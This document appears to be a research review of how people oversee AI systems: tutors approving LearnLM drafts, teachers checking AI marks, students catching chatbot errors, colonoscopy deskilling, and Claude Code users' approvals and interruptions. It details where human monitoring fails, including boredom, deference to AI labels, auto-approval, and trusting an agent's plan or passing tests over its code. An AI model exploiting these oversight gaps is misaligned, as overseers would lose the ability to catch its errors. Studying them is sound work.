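The researchers randomly assigned 91 of the 165 pupils to pre-written hints and the other 74 to tutoring. When a tutored pupil got the first question in a unit wrong, the platform randomly assigned them either a tutor working alone or one supervising LearnLM. The table shows how often pupils answered correctly afterwards, adjusted for their earlier performance, with 95% credible intervals in brackets. If the statistical model is right, each interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value.

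| | Written hint | Tutor alone | LearnLM with tutor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same question, second attempt | 65.4% (63.8–66.9) | 91.2% (88.5–93.6) | 93.0% (90.4–95.3) |
| Any later attempt in the unit | 86.8% (85.7–88.0) | 94.9% (92.6–96.8) | 95.4% (93.1–97.1) |
| First question in the next unit | 56.2% (54.2–58.2) | 60.7% (55.8–65.4) | 66.2% (61.1–71.2) |

Both kinds of tutoring clearly helped pupils correct a mistake more than the hints did. In the last row, pupils did 5.5 percentage points better after a LearnLM session than after a session with a tutor alone, with an interval of −1.4 to +12.4 points. The paper gives a 93.6% probability that LearnLM sessions really were better.

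That probably overstates the certainty a little. The 704 tutoring sessions in the comparison came from at most 74 pupils, and the analysis apparently treats sessions with the same pupil as independent, which would make the interval too narrow. The comparison also includes only pupils who started the next unit on the same day, which happened after about 75% of sessions with a tutor alone and 70% of those with LearnLM. If slower pupils more often ran out of time after a LearnLM session, leaving them out would make LearnLM look better than it was. But three of the five interviewed tutors said they had learned from LearnLM's drafts, and if they used its questions when they tutored alone, the measured difference would be too small.

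These results provide little evidence about the value of supervision, because no pupils used LearnLM without a tutor. A reader's comment under the No More Marking article points out that the tutors revised LearnLM's messages, but nobody revised the tutors' own. The trial therefore compared a tutor alone with a tutor and an AI together, and can't show how well the AI would have done by itself. Teachers who didn't know which version was which could compare the 926 original drafts with the tutors' replacements, which would at least show whether the changes were improvements.

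### Several pupils at once

During the trial, tutors switched between supervising LearnLM and writing their own messages within the same lesson, so the researchers couldn't measure how many pupils a supervisor can handle. They ran an informal simulation afterwards. Six tutors worked as usual while six others pretended to be pupils, opening a new chat every minute until the working tutor pressed a "HELP" button or left a chat inactive for more than a minute.

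| | Tutor alone | Tutor supervising LearnLM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chats at once | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Minutes per session | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| Sessions per hour | 35.4 | 41.2 |
| Estimated cost per session | £0.997 | £0.861 |

Supervising LearnLM let tutors keep about 50% more chats open, but each session took longer, so the estimated number of sessions per hour rose by only 16%. At 41 sessions an hour, a tutor has about 87 seconds per session. A typical session in the trial had about eight turns, so the tutor has roughly 11 seconds per turn to read the pupil's latest message, read the draft and decide whether to change it. An experienced tutor may manage this for a one-line question, but would have little time to check which answer the pupil chose earlier.

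The simulation measured when tutors could no longer keep up, but tutors who have stopped reading the AI's work can still keep up for a long time. People in the flight simulations missed more failures when they were distracted, so an employer should want to know how many errors tutors catch with three or four chats open before treating the extra capacity as a saving.

### Reviewing conversations afterwards

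Having to approve each message limits how many pupils a tutor can serve. A university can avoid that limit by letting the AI reply directly and having tutors read some of the conversations later. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors who did this for three months on a university statistics course. An AI learning assistant helped 159 students with their weekly exercises across 2,493 interactions. Each tutor had to read at least five conversations a week and write feedback on how the assistant should have behaved.

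All eight had the expertise to tutor the course, but they disliked the supervision. They called it boring, tedious and tiring, and said they kept giving the same feedback. They also couldn't see that their feedback changed anything. The lecturer wanted to assess its quality before letting it affect students, so the team used it only once, in week nine, to revise the assistant's instructions. One tutor said the work was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", because a tutor's job was to help students.

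The researchers changed the interface at the same time. Tutors could now filter conversations, save them for later, share them with each other, message students and receive comments on their own feedback. Tutors liked the filter because it let them choose more interesting conversations. They had already been swapping anonymised conversations privately, and the sharing feature gave them a sense of community. After the changes, seven of the eight gave higher ratings for mastery, which covers clear goals and feedback on their work. But they still doubted that their reviews made a difference, and all but one gave the work the same rating for sociability as before, or a lower one.

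If tutors use the popular filter to find interesting conversations, nobody may read the dull ones, which could contain just as many errors. A random sample would be less enjoyable to review but would show more about how the assistant usually behaves.

The tutors also lacked an agreed standard. One tutor noticed having criticised something in one conversation and taken the opposite view in another. Much of the feedback was about questions such as how much a hint should give away, which can't be settled by being good at statistics. Faas and colleagues argue that no interface can settle them either, so somebody in charge of the course has to decide what the assistant should do. Until then, nobody can calculate what share of bad hints tutors catch, because tutors would disagree about which hints were bad.

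Some tutors valued the work because they learned from how the assistant answered, as the Eedi tutors had. Faas and colleagues warn that this could make tutors worse supervisors, since people who learn from an AI what a good answer looks like are less able to judge its answers independently. The worry is reasonable, but tutors who learn a better way to explain fractions are also better tutors. The risk is greatest where tutors pick up the assistant's weaknesses along with its strengths.

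A study of eight tutors can show that a problem exists and describe it in detail, but it can't show how common the problem is. All eight called the work repetitive in the second workshop. Even if they were a random sample of such tutors, this would be compatible with about three in ten not finding the work repetitive. In fact, they all worked on the same course and discussed their experiences together. They also used the new interface for only about three weeks, near the end of term, when their other work was increasing. Most importantly, the study didn't measure how many of the assistant's errors the tutors caught. It therefore can't show that they stopped paying attention, even though boredom gives competent supervisors a reason to do so.

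### Graders who do the work again

Competent supervisors can also check too much. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), 12 people with grading experience in computer science or psychology had 20 minutes to oversee an AI that had marked student tests. Each person received 82 answers, which left about 15 seconds per answer.

Most started by marking every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and concluded they couldn't finish. On reflection, they suggested concentrating on answers with zero or full marks, unusual answers, or students whom the AI had narrowly failed. Some also suggested checking whichever answers were easiest or most fun.

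This is some evidence against the idea that people who can do a task will skim an AI's attempt at it. Their skill came with a habit of grading, and one participant said the layout of the answers made them revert to it. But the session was short and the AI was new to them. The same people might check far less after a term of rarely finding a mistake.

If graders mark everything again, the AI saves them no time. Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* (2026) reports on a trial of AI marking at UK universities and colleges, supported by the education technology body Jisc. The trial's initial findings were that keeping academics in charge is harder than it first appears, and that AI marking may not save them time in the long run.

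### Harsh marks and lenient marks

A larger experiment tested whether teachers correct a wrong mark less readily when they think an AI gave it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work in their own subject, with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10 and a list of which of the work's five parts were correct. The suggested mark was too harsh for some teachers' piece, which had four correct parts and deserved an 8, and too lenient for the others', which had one correct part and deserved a 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the suggested mark came from a colleague or from an AI, and the teacher then gave their own mark.

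The table shows how far, on average, the teachers' marks were from the fair mark. The last column adjusts for differences between teachers and gives a 95% confidence interval.

| | Colleague's mark | AI's mark | Adjusted difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought an AI had given it ended up 22% further from the fair mark than teachers who didn't. That figure is adjusted, and the simple averages differ by about 14%. Either way, the AI label lowered the student's mark by less than a third of a point out of ten.

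The label had no clear effect on how often teachers left lenient marks alone, although it should have made them do so more often if they were simply deferring to AI. The interval for lenient marks is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, but when the researchers analysed both kinds of mark together, the label's effect differed significantly between them.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that people take harshness as a sign of competence, so a strict AI seems more credible than a generous one. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Their analysis attributes 73% of the effect to the AI label making the grader seem more able, yet they also report that teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague, whether the mark was harsh or lenient. The teachers also gave these ratings after marking the work, so someone who had left the mark at 5 may have rated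 the grader highly to justify that decision.

Monash University's press release, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, leaves out the result for lenient marks. Its headline also fits poorly with the teachers' stated views, since their average willingness to let an AI grade was −1.03 on a scale from −5 to +5.

Teachers corrected lenient marks less fully than harsh ones, no matter who had supposedly given them. They may have been reluctant to take marks away from a student, as one of the graders in the workshops was. Some may also have thought the work deserved more than 2 for effort, which the researchers' fair mark doesn't take into account. If so, part of the gap between the teachers' marks and the fair mark reflects a disagreement about grading, but this can't explain why the AI label made a difference.

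Teachers had a list of which parts were correct, so lack of knowledge can't explain the label's effect either. They could have rejected the mark, but often didn't reject it completely. The label's effect on harsh marks was clear among teachers with a postgraduate degree, those under 51 and those confident with technology, but small and not significant among the rest. It didn't vary significantly with teaching experience. This suggests that education and technical confidence don't protect a supervisor from the label's influence, though some of the subgroup differences could be due to chance. A group more affected by the label could still give fairer marks overall.

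The experiment had no group of teachers who marked the same work without a suggestion, so it shows how much the AI label added to the error but not how much came from seeing a suggested 5. Each teacher also checked only one mark, in a survey that typically took about seven minutes. Someone marking 30 scripts from pupils they know might be more careful or more tired.

### An AI that advises the tutor

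The tutor can also lead, with the AI making suggestions. Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Tutor CoPilot* with FEV Tutor, a company that provided online maths tutoring to US schools. The tutor chats with the pupil as usual and can press a button to get a suggested reply based on the lesson topic and the last ten messages. The tutor can edit the reply, ask for another, or choose a different strategy, such as giving a hint or a simpler question.

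The researchers randomly assigned 900 tutors to have the button or not, and 782 were still taking part when the two-month trial began. They worked with about 1,800 pupils from nine schools. Pupils whose tutors had the button passed the short test at the end of a session 66% of the time, and the other pupils passed 62% of the time. The gain shrank as tutors' ratings rose. It was largest among tutors whom the company had rated lowest before the trial, whose pupils' pass rate rose from 56% to 65%. Tutors with the button also asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers.

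The lower-rated tutors' larger gains are what one would expect if the suggestions mostly supplied teaching skills that the better tutors already had. The gains don't show that the lower-rated tutors were good at checking the suggestions. They could have accepted more bad ones than their colleagues and still gained more overall, because their own replies left more room for improvement. Wang and colleagues didn't plant errors or report how often tutors sent a wrong suggestion. The company based its ratings on observing sessions, so the ratings don't measure how good the tutors were at maths.

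Tutors did notice one kind of flaw. In interviews with about 20 of those who had the button, some said its suggestions were "too smart" for the pupil and that they had to simplify them. An expert blind spot would impair this judgment, so it is encouraging that these tutors made it. However, nobody counted how many overly advanced suggestions tutors sent anyway.

Tutor CoPilot probably carries less risk of overreliance than approving AI drafts, because an AI error can reach the pupil only if the tutor asks for help and then sends the suggestion. Tutors used it only about 2,000 times in the trial's 4,136 sessions, about half of which were with tutors without access to it, so they wrote most of their replies themselves and kept practising. But the tool can't help tutors who don't realise they need it, whereas LearnLM's supervisors saw a draft every time.

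Wang and colleagues found no significant improvement on the end-of-year maths tests, though the trial may have been too short to affect them. The researchers planned to study next whether novice tutors keep the skills they learn from the suggestions. FEV Tutor closed in January 2025. In the LearnLM trial, which began four months later, the AI wrote drafts and experienced tutors checked them.

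## Trials of students who rely on AI tutors

A pupil who uses an AI tutor with no adult in between has to do the checking that the Eedi tutors did, usually without knowing how to do the maths. The pupil may believe a wrong answer, which is ordinary overreliance, or may get a right answer without learning how to reach it. In that case, the pupil is no better at solving the next problem or at noticing when an AI gets it wrong.

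A more accurate AI would give pupils fewer wrong answers, but it could also tempt them to copy more. A full test would therefore measure both how pupils respond to the AI's errors and what they can do without it afterward.

### Believing a wrong answer

Pupils can check some answers that they couldn't have worked out. For example, a pupil who can't solve 3x + 5 = 20 can still check the AI's answer of 5 by putting it back into the equation. Feedback on a pupil's own work is harder to check. In *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (2026), children shared their screens with Google's Gemini while they worked in Scratch, a visual programming language. The researchers classified 1,170 cases from classrooms. The child had made a mistake in 555 of them, and Gemini missed it in 371, about two-thirds. In one case, Gemini told the child that the blocks were now nested correctly when they weren't,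 which gave the child little reason to look again.

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, planted factual errors in the replies of a chatbot that taught introductory statistics. The 177 participants were college students and adult learners, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). They could consult an online textbook and search the web. Every reply had a button for reporting a problem, and participants were offered a small bonus for using it. They still had about a 15% chance of reporting an error.

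Participants who encountered chatbot errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% on the same problems for a group whose chatbot made no errors. Undetected errors also harmed people's learning and their confidence in their own ability. As in the trial with physicians in Pakistan, part of the gap in practice scores comes from the good advice that the comparison group received.

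Prior knowledge gave some protection, since people who knew less about statistics lost more accuracy when the chatbot was wrong. Some participants checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew. That works when their knowledge is right, but a beginner may notice no conflict or may share the chatbot's false belief. However, Stevens News links successful reporting to lower trust in the chatbot, experience with chatbots and being a native English speaker, and doesn't mention prior knowledge. People who knew more may have done better partly because they needed the replies less. The study was also quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

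Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, tried two remedies. Shorter replies helped learners detect errors involving a logical fallacy, but didn't make them consult other resources more. A chatbot that always expressed uncertainty persuaded fewer people of its wrong answers, but had mixed effects on learning. One would expect this, because a constant warning gives people a reason to doubt every reply without helping them tell which ones are wrong, so they may ignore good explanations too.

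Students can also misapply good advice. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (Niousha, Smith and colleagues, 2026) analysed 10,235 submissions from a programming course at the University of California, Berkeley, where an AI tutor comments on any code that fails a test. Depending on the assignment and the version of the tutor, students acted on 64% to 86% of its sentences, but applied only 26% to 60% of that advice correctly. An AI model made these judgments, though it mostly agreed with human judges on a small sample. The Berkeley students found out immediately whether their new code passed, but students without an automatic grader might not find out until the exam.

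### Getting a right answer without learning

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial of this problem. Nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school practised maths with a plain chatbot that worked like ChatGPT, with a guarded tutor that gave hints without revealing the answer, or without AI. They then took a test on the same topic without AI. The table compares both AI groups with the pupils who had none. Its figures come from KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, except for the test result for the guarded tutor group.

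| | Plain chatbot | Guarded tutor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Practice problems solved | 48% more | 127% more |
| Score on the later test | 17% lower | Little or no loss |

Pupils who practised with the plain chatbot did worse on the test than if they had practised alone. The guarded tutor more than doubled the number of practice problems pupils solved, but its main benefit on the test was avoiding that harm. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both chatbots were working very well.

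The trial doesn't fully separate copying from overreliance. KQED reports that the plain chatbot solved only about half of the problems correctly. The researchers had given the guarded tutor the right solutions, however, so pupils with the plain chatbot may have learned less because they copied answers, believed wrong ones, or both. Testing a third chatbot that gave away answers but was always right would have shown how much of the 17% loss came from copying.

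*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) found a similar difference between assisted and unassisted work in a university course on mathematical proof. Researchers gave 75 students early access to an AI support system and made 78 others wait. Early access raised homework scores by 2.56 points. On a midterm taken without AI, the early group scored 2.47 points lower after adjustment for an earlier exam, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.60 points lower to 0.66 points higher. The midterm difference could be due to chance, but the better homework probably didn't reflect better understanding.

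AI help doesn't always get in the way of learning, though. Karny, Mayer and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with AI Assistance*, had 189 adults play an online game in which they planned routes to catch moving objects. Players scored higher when an AI suggested their next move, and those who lost the AI halfway through did no worse afterwards than people who had never had it. But the game lasted only 16 minutes, and players had to make every move themselves, whereas a pupil who copies a solution may do none of the steps.

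### Programmers who have to check code later

Hamsa Bastani told Knowledge at Wharton that people who use AI as a crutch may never build the skills they need to use it effectively. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested a version of this concern with software developers who had to learn an unfamiliar Python library for asynchronous programming, in which a program switches between tasks instead of waiting for each to finish. Anthropic, which published the research, says it was motivated partly by oversight, because people will still need to catch an AI's errors when it writes most of the code.

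Half of the 52 developers had AI assistance. They scored 4.15 points lower than the others on a 27-point quiz afterwards, a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations, according to Engineer's Codex. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which test the ability to find errors in code. The AI group's median time was 19.5 minutes, against 23 for the others, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

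Debugging is close to what a supervisor of an AI coding agent does, so this is better evidence about future supervision than a general exam would be. It is still indirect, because the experiment didn't measure how many planted errors each group caught in an AI's code. The quiz also came after a single short session, and someone who uses a library every day for a month may learn it with or without AI.

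In the paper, the developers with AI were no slower and didn't lose skills they already had. They failed to pick up a new one, which is different from the deskilling of people who used to do a job unaided. The paper therefore doesn't show that AI makes you slower or dumber, although Goedecke observes in *How does AI impact skill formation?* that people treat it as proof of both. The result may matter more for supervision than it first appears, because software changes constantly. An experienced programmer who learns each new library through an AI could end up checking code that they don't understand well enough to debug.

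Shen and Tamkin also found that some ways of using AI preserved learning, namely those in which people stayed mentally engaged instead of handing over the task. The AI group had only 26 people, so only a handful of developers showed each pattern of use. Those who stayed engaged may also have been more interested to begin with.

### Classroom trials reported in 2026

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in which the AI tutor was part of a lesson that a teacher planned and led. The trial enrolled 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classrooms in Sierra Leone. Researchers randomly chose half the classrooms to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature in two of their four weekly maths lessons for eight weeks. The teacher introduced the topic and wrote starting prompts, pupils worked with Gemini in pairs, and the class then discussed what they had learned.

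Pupils in those classrooms scored 0.26 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49) on a test that an outside firm wrote and administered. A gain of that size would move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. Classrooms averaged about 15 hours with Gemini, and 69% of pupils reached the 12 hours that the researchers had asked for. About 76% of Gemini's messages contained a guiding question, and only 2% contained a direct solution.

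Some of the gain may have come through the teachers. In focus groups, they said Gemini had taught them new ways to explain fractions, ratios and place value, and several used it to prepare lessons. Many of them also taught classrooms without Gemini, so anything they learned from it and used there would make the measured effect too small.

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) report a two-year trial with pupils who were behind in maths at 18 middle schools in Tennessee. In randomly chosen grades, these pupils spent their daily remedial sessions on Khan Academy, a practice website, where they could open its AI tutor, Khanmigo, with one click. Khanmigo withholds answers and asks guiding questions. Maths scores rose by about 0.06 standard deviations over a school year, and by about 0.08 in the second year alone. Research on Khan Academy without the AI tutor suggests similar gains per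 hour of practice.

Khanmigo can't have contributed much to those gains, because pupils rarely used it. In the second year, 96% of the 563 pupils with message records tried it at least once, but the median pupil wrote to it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Just 14.5% of messages contained a maths question or a step of reasoning. Most of the rest were bare answers, clicks on suggested prompts, or messages such as "idk". When Khan Academy made the tutor open by default in January 2026, pupils wrote to it no more often than before.

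*Making AI Tutoring Productive* tested the AI separately from the practice software. More than 6,000 pupils in the same district used another practice program, some with AI help and some without. Those with AI attempted fewer questions but answered them more accurately. Oreopoulos and Low report a small, imprecisely estimated positive effect on a short test a week later.

*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports the most discouraging result. The trial included 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at a large US public university. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation on the course website by 0.90. Across all courses, grades fell by 0.29 standard deviations, a drop not quite significant at the 5% level. First-generation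 students seem to have lost more. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tutor may have reduced students' engagement with existing learning activities.

| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | US university |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher's part | Planned and led each AI lesson | Supervised small remedial groups | Taught a course that included an AI tutor |
| What students did | Worked with Gemini for about 15 hours | Practised for about 11 hours in the second year, mostly without writing to the tutor | Took part much less on the course website |
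| Outcome | Test run by an outside firm | District's regular maths test | Final course grade |
| Without AI? | Presumably | Presumably | Not necessarily |
| Effect in standard deviations | +0.26 | +0.06 per school year | −0.37 |

### Differences that could explain the results

Gemini and Khanmigo both mostly withheld answers, so that safeguard can't explain why pupils gained more in Sierra Leone than in Tennessee. The number of hours was also fairly similar. But pupils used those hours very differently, because teachers in Sierra Leone built the lesson around talking to the AI, while pupils in Tennessee could ignore it and usually did.

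The trials also differed in what students had instead of the AI. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, while 14 of the 18 Tennessee schools gave the comparison group other maths software. Oreopoulos and Low note that earlier kinds of teaching software also had larger effects where they replaced especially weak instruction. Either difference could explain the gap, and how much each contributed is unknown because neither trial varied the teacher's role while keeping the AI the same.

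The university result is harder to explain. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found a gain of 0.32 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). Chance is unlikely to explain the difference from Liu's result. Instructors designed the trial's AI tools, so the tools may have fit the courses better. The researchers also measured learning with assessments that AI couldn't help with, typically supervised exams on paper.

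Final grades, by contrast, usually include coursework. If students without the course tutor did their coursework with an ordinary chatbot, they could have earned higher marks without learning more. Participation may also count towards the grade, so using the course website less could lower a student's grade even if they learned just as much. These are guesses about Liu's trial, and a supervised exam for both groups would test them. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) contrasts Liu's trial with a more encouraging study of AI-powered maths practice in middle school. Age alone is also a doubtful explanation for the difference, because the students in the 19-university trial gained too.

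Restricting access to an AI doesn't always help students. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, gave 334 university students a textbook to prepare for an exam with prizes or payment at stake. Some also had an AI tutor from the start, and others could use it only after a period of reading alone. Access to the AI raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations on average, and students with unrestricted access scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who had to wait, according to *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning*.

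A delay is a different restriction from withholding answers, so this contradicts the Turkish trial less directly than it seems to. Fischer's students also had a reason to learn the material, whereas a pupil with practice problems may just want to finish them. But Fischer's finding does count against Tiffany Li's suggestion that chatbots may suit students better once they have learned the basics. Li was concerned about AI that makes mistakes, so the best time to introduce it may depend on how often it is wrong.

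Most experiments have found some benefit. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) pools 14 other studies and estimates an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). Its own experiment also found higher test scores, though the gain faded. Students who had used AI were more likely to break the rules on the first test, so some scores in this research may reflect help on tests that were meant to be unaided.

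### Students who already know more

In Sierra Leone, pupils who started with stronger maths gained more from Gemini. Each extra standard deviation of initial skill added about 0.2 to the effect. This fits the planted-error study, where the chatbot's mistakes harmed beginners most. Wang and colleagues found the reverse for tutors who received AI suggestions. Oreopoulos and Low found no clear difference by prior achievement, though they could have detected only a large one.

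Google suspects that a lack of motivation, digital skills and reading ability holds weaker pupils back. Reading scores at the start of the trial didn't predict who benefited, which is some evidence against reading ability as a cause. But most pupils read so poorly that their scores may have varied too little to show an effect.

The difference between year groups is harder to explain. The estimated effect was −0.08 in grade 7 and about +0.35 in grade 8. Initial skill could account for that gap only if the older pupils had started more than two standard deviations ahead. Only 16 of the classrooms were in grade 7, so a few unusual classes or teachers could be responsible.

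Google's analysis of the chats counted guiding questions and direct solutions but not mistakes. Because pupils shared devices, nobody could match a pupil's chats to their test score. The trial therefore can't show whether weaker pupils gained less because they believed more of Gemini's errors or because they learned less from its correct explanations.

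## Evidence from AI systems in everyday use

Records from working systems rarely show which outputs were wrong or what each supervisor would have done without the AI. Researchers who use these records have to find a substitute for a controlled experiment, and some substitutes are much better than others.

### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

When someone in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, reports suspected child abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate. Since August 2016, the workers have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, which a statistical model calculates from the county's records on the family. By default, the county investigates reports with the highest scores, and a worker needs a manager's approval to decide otherwise.

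For a time, a software fault gave the model wrong values for some of its inputs, so some scores were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used these mistakes in place of planted errors, comparing the score each worker saw with what it should have been. If two calls both showed a 16 but one should have shown a 9, workers who relied only on the display would be equally likely to investigate either. Instead, workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where they needed a manager's approval to depart from it.

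Workers who ignored the scores completely would have produced the same pattern. But De-Arteaga and colleagues also compared decisions from before and after the county introduced the tool and found that it had changed what workers did, so they were using the scores without following them blindly.

The call workers had information that the model lacked. It used stored records, while they had heard the allegation and could look up the family's history. In the radiology experiments, by contrast, the doctor and the AI read the same X-ray. Skitka's students also had their own accurate information, from gauges, but they had to take their attention off another task to use it. The call workers gathered their information as a normal part of taking the call.

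This is encouraging evidence about experienced staff, but it doesn't give a catch rate, because the corrected score is only a better prediction and nobody knows which families really needed a visit. The workers also may not have noticed a fault in the tool. They could have disagreed with a score because the call sounded more or less serious than the score implied. That protects a family just as well, but it wouldn't lead anyone to report the fault. The study also can't show that experience made the difference, since it had no comparison group of novices with the same information.

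### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Bainbridge worried that operators would lose skill at tasks that a machine did for them. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues reported the best-known field evidence of such deskilling in medicine, from four Polish colonoscopy centres, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025).

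At the end of 2021, the centres introduced software that highlights possible polyps on the video screen. After that, the examination date determined whether the doctor had the software. The researchers compared how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

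| | Procedures | At least one adenoma found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

In procedures without AI, the adenoma detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. If that was a real loss of skill, then for every 1,000 patients examined, doctors would have missed adenomas in about 60 whose adenomas they would previously have found.

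The earlier procedures are a weak substitute for a control group because other things changed too. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, nearly three-quarters more than in the first, so doctors may have been more rushed or tired. The patients were also different people. Adjusting for age and sex didn't remove the fall, but the second group could have been healthier in ways the researchers didn't measure.

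Detection with AI was no higher than it had been before the software was introduced, although randomised trials have usually found that such software raises detection. A busier schedule or healthier patients could have lowered later detection rates both with and without AI. Doctors could also have lost skill, with the software making up for only part of the loss. The figures are consistent with either explanation.

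Three months is also a short time in which to lose a skill built up over 2,000 procedures. A doctor who is used to waiting for a box to appear on the screen might instead search less actively on days without it. That would be a change of habit, which a few weeks of practice without the software might reverse. The effect on the patient is the same either way, but a hospital deciding between occasional AI-free days and full retraining would want to know whether its doctors had lost skill or changed their habits.

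A stronger study would randomly assign some doctors to continue working without AI for a year and then test everyone unaided. It would also need to test how often each group rejected the software's mistakes, because the Polish figures cover only unaided accuracy. A doctor whose unaided accuracy has fallen has not necessarily become worse at judging the software's suggestions.

### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

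Claude Code asks the user's permission before it takes certain actions, such as running a command, unless the user has turned on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users automatically approved all actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users.

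People may learn to supervise more selectively. A beginner approves each file before the agent opens it, while an experienced user lets the agent run and stops it when it goes wrong. Anthropic has reported that users approve 93% of the permission requests they see. If most of those requests are harmless, a person who stops answering them may have more attention left for the important ones.

The figures are equally consistent with a less comforting explanation, that users object to fewer of the agent's actions overall. Once users switch approvals off, they can stop the agent only by interrupting it, so interruptions would rise even if they objected less often. The agent may also have finished several unwanted steps by the time they notice. Users who reach 750 sessions also aren't a random sample of beginners, and may have had easier tasks or trusted the agent more from the start.

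To tell these explanations apart, Anthropic would need to know what share of bad actions each group stopped. Experience with an agent is also different from competence at the task. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, programmers who often used AI agents fixed no more silent defects than those who didn't, although better Python programmers fixed more.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) tries to measure expertise at the task itself. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript and rated how much the user seemed to know about the task. An accountant who knew exactly which rules a script had to enforce could count as an expert without knowing Python, while a senior engineer asking a first question about a new language would count as a beginner.

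| | Novice | Expert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent's actions per instruction | 5 | 12 |
| Words of output per instruction | 600 | 3,200 |
| Verified success in sessions that ran into trouble | 4% | 15% |

Across all sessions, novices reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Novices abandoned 19% of troubled sessions without any code written, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Anthropic compared sessions that were similar in type of work, value and subject, so the gap isn't simply due to experts choosing easier jobs.

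An expert gets more work out of each instruction, but also has more to check. At 250 words a minute, reading 3,200 words takes about 13 minutes and reading 600 takes under two and a half. Experts may not need to read everything, because a precise instruction leaves the agent less room to go wrong. Across all sessions, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. The 70% figure may be too high, since the analysts in Anthropic's own trial often adopted a method the agent had argued for and regarded the choice as their own.

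This study is good evidence that knowledge helps people get results from an agent, but much weaker evidence that knowledgeable people catch the agent's mistakes. It used the model's rating of expertise instead of a skills test, and that rating depends partly on what users ask Claude to verify and whether they correct it. People who check carefully are therefore more likely to be rated as experts.

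The measure of success causes a bigger problem. A session counts as a verified success if the model rates it as successful and there is solid evidence, such as passing tests, saved work or the user's confirmation. A session can meet that standard even if the developer accepts code without noticing a fault that the tests don't cover. An expert who spots the fault and objects, however, adds to the evidence that the session ran into trouble. Many missed errors would show up only in what happened to the code afterwards, which Anthropic acknowledges it can't see.

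### Plans and tests as proof

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about what they do when they let an agent run. Most had at least seven years of programming experience, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did.

These developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They did much of their supervising beforehand, by restricting what it could do, agreeing on a plan with it and dividing the job into small pieces. Some wrote the hardest few lines themselves to show the agent what they wanted. A log of approvals and interruptions would contain almost none of this, so a developer who looks passive in the data may have prevented several errors before the agent started.

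The developers ran into trouble when they reviewed the result. Several treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, and checked the plan instead of the code. Others treated passing tests as proof that the code was right. Reading test results is much quicker than reading code, but the developers knew they could rely on the results only if the tests were good. One suggested that with perfect tests, nobody would need to look at the code.

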